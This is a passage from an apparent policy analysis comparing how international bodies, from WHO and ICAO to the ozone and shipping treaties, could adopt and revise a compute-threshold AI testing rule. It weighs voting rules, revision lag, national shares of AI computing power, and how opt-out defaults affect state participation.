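Krisch's work suggests a different reply, that keeping the consent rule does not keep states equal. When powerful governments work around the rule, weaker states have little say in the results. This already happens to some extent with AI, where American controls on chip exports and the EU's AI Act affect companies and governments in countries that never voted on either. A small state might be better off with an Assembly that can outvote it than with decisions it has no vote on.

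That argument has little appeal for the United States or China, the countries able to act alone. Helfer's concern about compliance also applies most to them. An outvoted major power could ignore a resolution, and the Assembly, which struggles even to collect its dues, would have no practical way to make it obey.

The other common objection is that equal votes are unfair to people in large countries. China has about 1.4 billion inhabitants and Nauru about 13,000, but each has one vote. The World Federalist Movement – Canada (2017) pointed out that the 65 least populous states, with about 1 percent of the world's people, could block a two-thirds decision. Defenders of equal votes answer that small countries bring experience and interests that would have little influence if votes depended only on population. *The General Assembly* partly agrees and warns that votes based on population alone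 would give the most populous countries something close to a veto over major decisions.

Weighted voting has its own problems. Weighting votes by wealth gives rich countries more influence. Weighting them by population gives a government votes for everyone it rules, even people who had no part in choosing it. The Second Charter partly addresses this with an elected assembly whose members could not take instructions from their governments. But countries could let their legislatures choose the members, and a legislature controlled by a ruling party would probably choose people who agreed with that party. The Global Governance Forum cites an index that classed just over 39 percent of countries as authoritarian in 2023.

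None of these proposals weights votes or seats by a country's part in developing frontier AI. India, which has no frontier developer, would have almost as many votes as the United States under Schwartzberg's formula and nearly twice as many seats in the Parliamentary Assembly. That makes sense if the purpose is to represent everyone AI might harm. A double majority like the ozone treaty's would work better for getting the United States and China to accept the results, but it could bring back the veto that the reformers want to remove.

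## Speed and coverage compared: one AI safety rule taken through each route

To compare the procedures on the same rule, suppose governments agree that any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must test it for dangerous capabilities and give the results to its national authority. Every six months, an expert panel proposes a new threshold. As in the earlier illustration, the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, so each revision lowers the threshold by about 29 percent, to 7.1 × 10²⁵ after six months and 5 × 10²⁵ after a year.

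No existing body could adopt this rule now without a treaty change or, in the Security Council's case, a finding that AI threatens the peace. The table shows how each procedure would work if governments extended it to AI, all 193 UN members took part, and the body using it could vote every six months. "Revisions behind" is the number of newer versions the body has adopted while an older one is still in force.

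| Route | Body and vote | Shortest wait after the vote | Revisions behind | Way out | Blocking threshold after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | All members, by majority | None, but it does not bind | 0 | Ignore it | None |
| Council of Europe treaty | Committee of Ministers, then acceptance by every party | 30 days after the last acceptance; 4½ to 8 years on past experience | 9 to 16 | Leave on three to four months' notice | One party |
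| Health regulations | Assembly, simple majority | 12 months | 2 | Reject the revision within ten months | None |
| Vehicle regulations (1958 Agreement) | Committee of all parties, four-fifths | 6 months | 1 | Leave the regulation on a year's notice | More than one-fifth (39 states) |
| Ship safety rules | Committee of all parties, two-thirds | 18 months | 3 | Object to the revision | More than one-third (65 states), or states with half of the world fleet |
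| Ozone adjustments | Meeting of all parties, two-thirds with two separate majorities | 6 months | 1 | Leave the Protocol on a year's notice | None |
| Aviation standards | Council of 36, two-thirds | About 8 months | 1 or 2 | Report a difference | Majority (97 states) |
| Security Council resolution | Council of 15, nine votes and no veto | None | 0 | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | United States and China, both agreeing | None in an emergency | 0 | Leave on a year's notice | None |
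| Binding Triad | General Assembly, three separate counts | None | 0 | None | None |

The table has no row for China's new organization in Shanghai because its agreement gives it no evident power to bind members on AI rules. Under the vehicle forum's 1998 Agreement, a government would only have to consider adopting each new threshold into its national law.

### How far behind the rule would run

Suppose a body adopts version 1 of the threshold in January 2027, version 2 that July and version 3 in January 2028. With a twelve-month wait, as at WHO, version 1 takes effect on the day the body adopts version 3, so companies start following a limit of 10²⁶ when the body has just chosen 5 × 10²⁵. If the body keeps revising the threshold every six months, the version in force stays two versions behind. With a six-month wait, as under the ozone and vehicle rules, version 2 takes effect when the body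 adopts version 3, so the rule is always one version behind. With aviation's eight-month wait, the rule would be two versions behind for two months after each vote and one behind for the next four.

Each version also becomes more outdated while it is in force. With WHO's wait, the threshold would be twice as high as it should be on its first day and 2.8 times as high six months later, just before the next version replaced it. With a six-month wait, it would be 1.4 times as high as it should be on its first day and twice as high just before replacement.

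These figures assume the panel's estimate is current on the day of the vote, but most of the procedures require governments to see a proposal well before then. WHO members must receive the text four months ahead, and parties to the ozone and shipping treaties six months ahead. Under those two treaties, the panel would have to send out each new threshold on the day the body adopted the previous one.

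How often a body meets can matter more than the waiting period. The World Health Assembly and the ozone parties normally meet once a year, although both can hold extra sessions. With yearly votes and a six-month wait, the threshold under the ozone procedure would reach 2.8 times the right level before each replacement. The ICAO Council has a longer wait but meets several times a year, and two votes a year would keep the threshold below 2.3 times the right level.

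Shipping would do worst among the working systems if the four-year cycle applied. The committee would adopt eight revisions in each cycle, and all eight would enter into force on the same date. Seven would already be out of date by then, and the eighth would be about 45 times too high by the end of its four years in force.

A body could avoid much of this delay by voting on the threshold it expects to need when the rule takes effect. The ozone parties did something similar in 1990, when they voted to end CFCs by 2000. If an Assembly with a twelve-month wait halved the threshold in advance, and the computation needed for a given capability also halved, the new limit would be right on its first day. If the computation needed fell by a factor of three, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the limit would be 1.5 times too high instead of three times. Companies would also know the next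 thresholds a year ahead and have time to prepare their tests. But governments would have to accept a forecast of progress in algorithms, which companies keep secret.

The other remedy is to keep the threshold outside the rule, as ICAO does with its technical instructions. Each new threshold could then become binding within six weeks of the vote, but governments would give up most of their chance to refuse it.

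### Counting states and counting computing power

Eleven governments rejected WHO's pandemic reforms, leaving 185 of the 196 parties, or 94 percent, on course to follow the new text. If the same eleven rejected the AI testing rule, it would cover the same share of states but not the United States, which is one of the eleven.

Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production, that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. If the United States stayed outside the rule, the other 185 parties would have at most 28 percent of that computing power. If China also refused, at most 18 percent would remain. If only the United States and China accepted the rule and the other 191 states refused, it would cover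 82 percent.

An older count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), similarly found that the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the large AI chip clusters it examined, and China 15 percent. The American share is so large that the exact figure hardly changes the result.

China's share of the world's AI computing power is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. The number of chips smuggled into China is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total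 at 17.1 million. Together, these figures imply a Chinese share of roughly 9 to 17 percent. A rule that China alone refused would therefore still cover more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power.

National shares of AI computing power are only a rough guide to where the risk is. Epoch AI thinks most of this computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers, since much of it runs existing products or belongs to companies that train no frontier models. Frontier training is even more concentrated. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated computation used to train those models, so a rule that both countries refused would cover almost none of that computation.

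Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of it is in data centers abroad, where host governments could apply the rule even if the United States refused. But a company could avoid the tests by training its largest models in the United States.

The location of AI computing capacity could also change between the vote and the day the rule takes effect. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, if a rule took effect twelve months after the vote, about 70 percent of the capacity then in place would have been added since the vote. With a six-month wait, the share would be 45 percent. Growth may now be slower. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was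 growing about 2.5 times a year, down from a surge in 2023. Even so, a country that hosted few data centers at the time of the vote could have many a year later. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the American lead fragile because of domestic limits on power supply and permits, and notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. If one of those states rejected the rule, it could also offer developers an exemption from testing.

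An outdated threshold exempts different models than a country's opt-out does. If the limit should be 5 × 10²⁵ but the version in force still sets it at 10²⁶, companies can skip the tests for models between those two figures, but the largest models still have to pass them. If the United States opts out, the largest models are the most likely to escape testing. For this rule, a delay of one or two revisions would therefore do less harm than an American opt-out. That would change if developers learned to build dangerous models with far less computation, because an outdated threshold would then exempt the models that most needed testing.

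The routes also differ in how firmly they would bind the two leading countries once both had accepted. Either country could opt out of a revision and remain a member under the health, shipping or aviation model, but it would have to withdraw to avoid one under the ozone or vehicle model. Withdrawal would require a year's notice, which would give its rival time to respond.

### What happens when silence counts as yes

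Direct adoption with an opt-out relies on governments doing nothing. Research has found that individuals tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do not choose, and Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, asked whether states behave similarly. The study compared treaties that let governments choose whether the International Court of Justice can decide disputes about the treaty, but that present this choice in different forms. A government can usually accept or avoid the Court with a short declaration, so the form should make little difference if governments simply weigh advantages and disadvantages.

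van Aaken (2014), in *Behavioral International Law and Economics*, reports the results. Where the treaty gave the Court jurisdiction and states had only an implied right to refuse it, 95 percent accepted. Where the treaty expressly allowed them to opt out, 80 percent still accepted. Where they had to opt in, an average of only 5 percent did. Applied to all 193 UN members, these rates would mean about 154 states under an opt-out clause and about ten under an opt-in clause.

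Governments rarely accept the Court's jurisdiction under individual treaties. Hyvarinen notes in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* that only the Netherlands had done so under the UN climate convention. ELAC (2023), an Oxford research institute, found that four of the 34 parties to a protocol on heavy metal pollution had done so.

But some of the difference between 95, 80 and 5 percent in Galbraith's comparison must come from the subject and period of the treaties. Negotiators chose the form of each clause, and they probably chose opt-in clauses where they expected resistance. ELAC studied 239 treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General and found that environmental treaties since 1985 have either used opt-in clauses or given the Court no compulsory role. It suggests that governments dislike taking environmental disputes to court anyway, because the damage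 is spread widely and the evidence is technical. Opt-out clauses are common in treaties on crime and drugs, which mostly deal with people whom governments want to stop. Ten of the twelve crime and drug treaties concluded between 1989 and 2005 had them. Most of the treaties that leave the right to refuse unstated date from the 1940s and 1950s.

Governments also opt in more often in other settings. By ELAC's count, 74 states, about 38 percent of UN members, have made a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with other states that have done the same. Many attached exceptions, and sixteen excluded disputes about armed conflict or military matters.

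A comparison within human rights treaties gives better support to Galbraith's explanation, because the subject stays much the same. Some of these treaties let states accept extra monitoring of their compliance by opting in under a clause of the main treaty, while others put that commitment in a separate optional protocol. The legal effect is the same, but according to van Aaken, governments have been much more willing to join the protocols. Galbraith attributes this to the greater visibility of a separate document. For AI, this suggests that if negotiators could not agree on an opt-out, a separate testing protocol would attract more states than an optional clause in a general treaty.

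It is uncertain how far findings about individuals apply to governments, where ministries, parliaments and lawyers all take part in a decision. *Deadlines as Behavior in Diplomacy and International Law* (Galbraith 2015), a later study of a different effect, concluded that such findings probably have at least modest relevance to international affairs, but that considerable uncertainty remains.

A testing rule would also impose costs on developers from the first day, whereas accepting the Court's jurisdiction places no burden on a government until another state sues it. ELAC found that disarmament treaties never give the Court compulsory jurisdiction, not even through an opt-in clause, because the subject is so close to national security. Like the crime treaties, a testing rule would control private actors. But the United States and China regard their AI companies as a source of national strength,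 so a default is unlikely to lead either of them to accept a rule this important. The Trump administration rejected the 2024 amendments despite WHO's default.

A deadline can also push a government to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States had ratified it. Three weeks earlier, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told senators that missing the date would keep the country off the treaty's Executive Council for at least a year, and the Senate approved the treaty just in time. Galbraith thinks that Albright overstated some of the consequences, but that the deadline was still critical to moving the Senate. It worked because the administration wanted the treaty. WHO's deadline also prompted an administration to act, but that administration disliked the amendments and rejected them.

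Defaults would thus mainly bring in governments that have no strong view of the rule, including most of those without frontier developers. This would still be useful because developers would have fewer places to move to. But revising the rule every six months would make the opt-out harder to manage. With WHO's ten-month period for refusing, a parliament would have two versions of the threshold pending for eight months of every year. Some governments refused WHO's 2024 amendments because they lacked time, even with only one set pending. Smaller states might miss a revision that they would have refused. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, records the concern that states with limited diplomatic capacity could acquire duties without having consented to them.

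Refusals would also accumulate. WHO's last two revisions alone left fourteen states outside at least one of them. One possible remedy, which van Aaken mentions, is to make states renew their opt-outs after a set period and to treat failure to renew as acceptance. For a testing rule, this would bring back governments that had refused only for lack of time, but not governments willing to renew their refusal every year.

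### Where the cases agree and differ

Direct adoption has worked mainly in narrow fields, such as wheeled vehicles or listed chemicals. A testing duty for AI models above a threshold is worded just as narrowly, but the same model may write software, advise patients and help design weapons, so a government that accepted the rule would accept some control over a large part of its economy.

Technical changes pass more easily than political ones, even within one organization. In shipping, for example, governments agreed on radio equipment but not on a charge for emissions. A compute threshold looks technical, especially if governments have already agreed on how to measure computation. But the first vote, on whether companies must test and who sees the results, would be political. So would any revision that brought a country's leading company under the rule for the first time.

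The cases differ most in whether each government wants the others to follow the same rule. Pilots, shipowners and carmakers save money or avoid accidents when standards match across borders. Protecting the ozone layer offered no such advantage, so the parties relied on trade restrictions and funding to keep every country in the agreement.

AI testing could belong to either group. Once large markets required the tests, developers would have a reason to want a single rule and test results that every country accepted. But each country would still have an incentive to let its own companies skip the tests while its rivals complied.

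The shipping and aviation rules and the ozone treaty all penalize outsiders, but the health regulations do not, so the eleven governments that refused the reforms lost little. Even a small penalty can influence a legislature if companies fear it. Albright told senators that American chemical manufacturers risked serious losses from the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions if the country stayed out. Galbraith notes that the restrictions would at first have covered only chemicals used almost entirely for weapons, which American companies were presumably not exporting.
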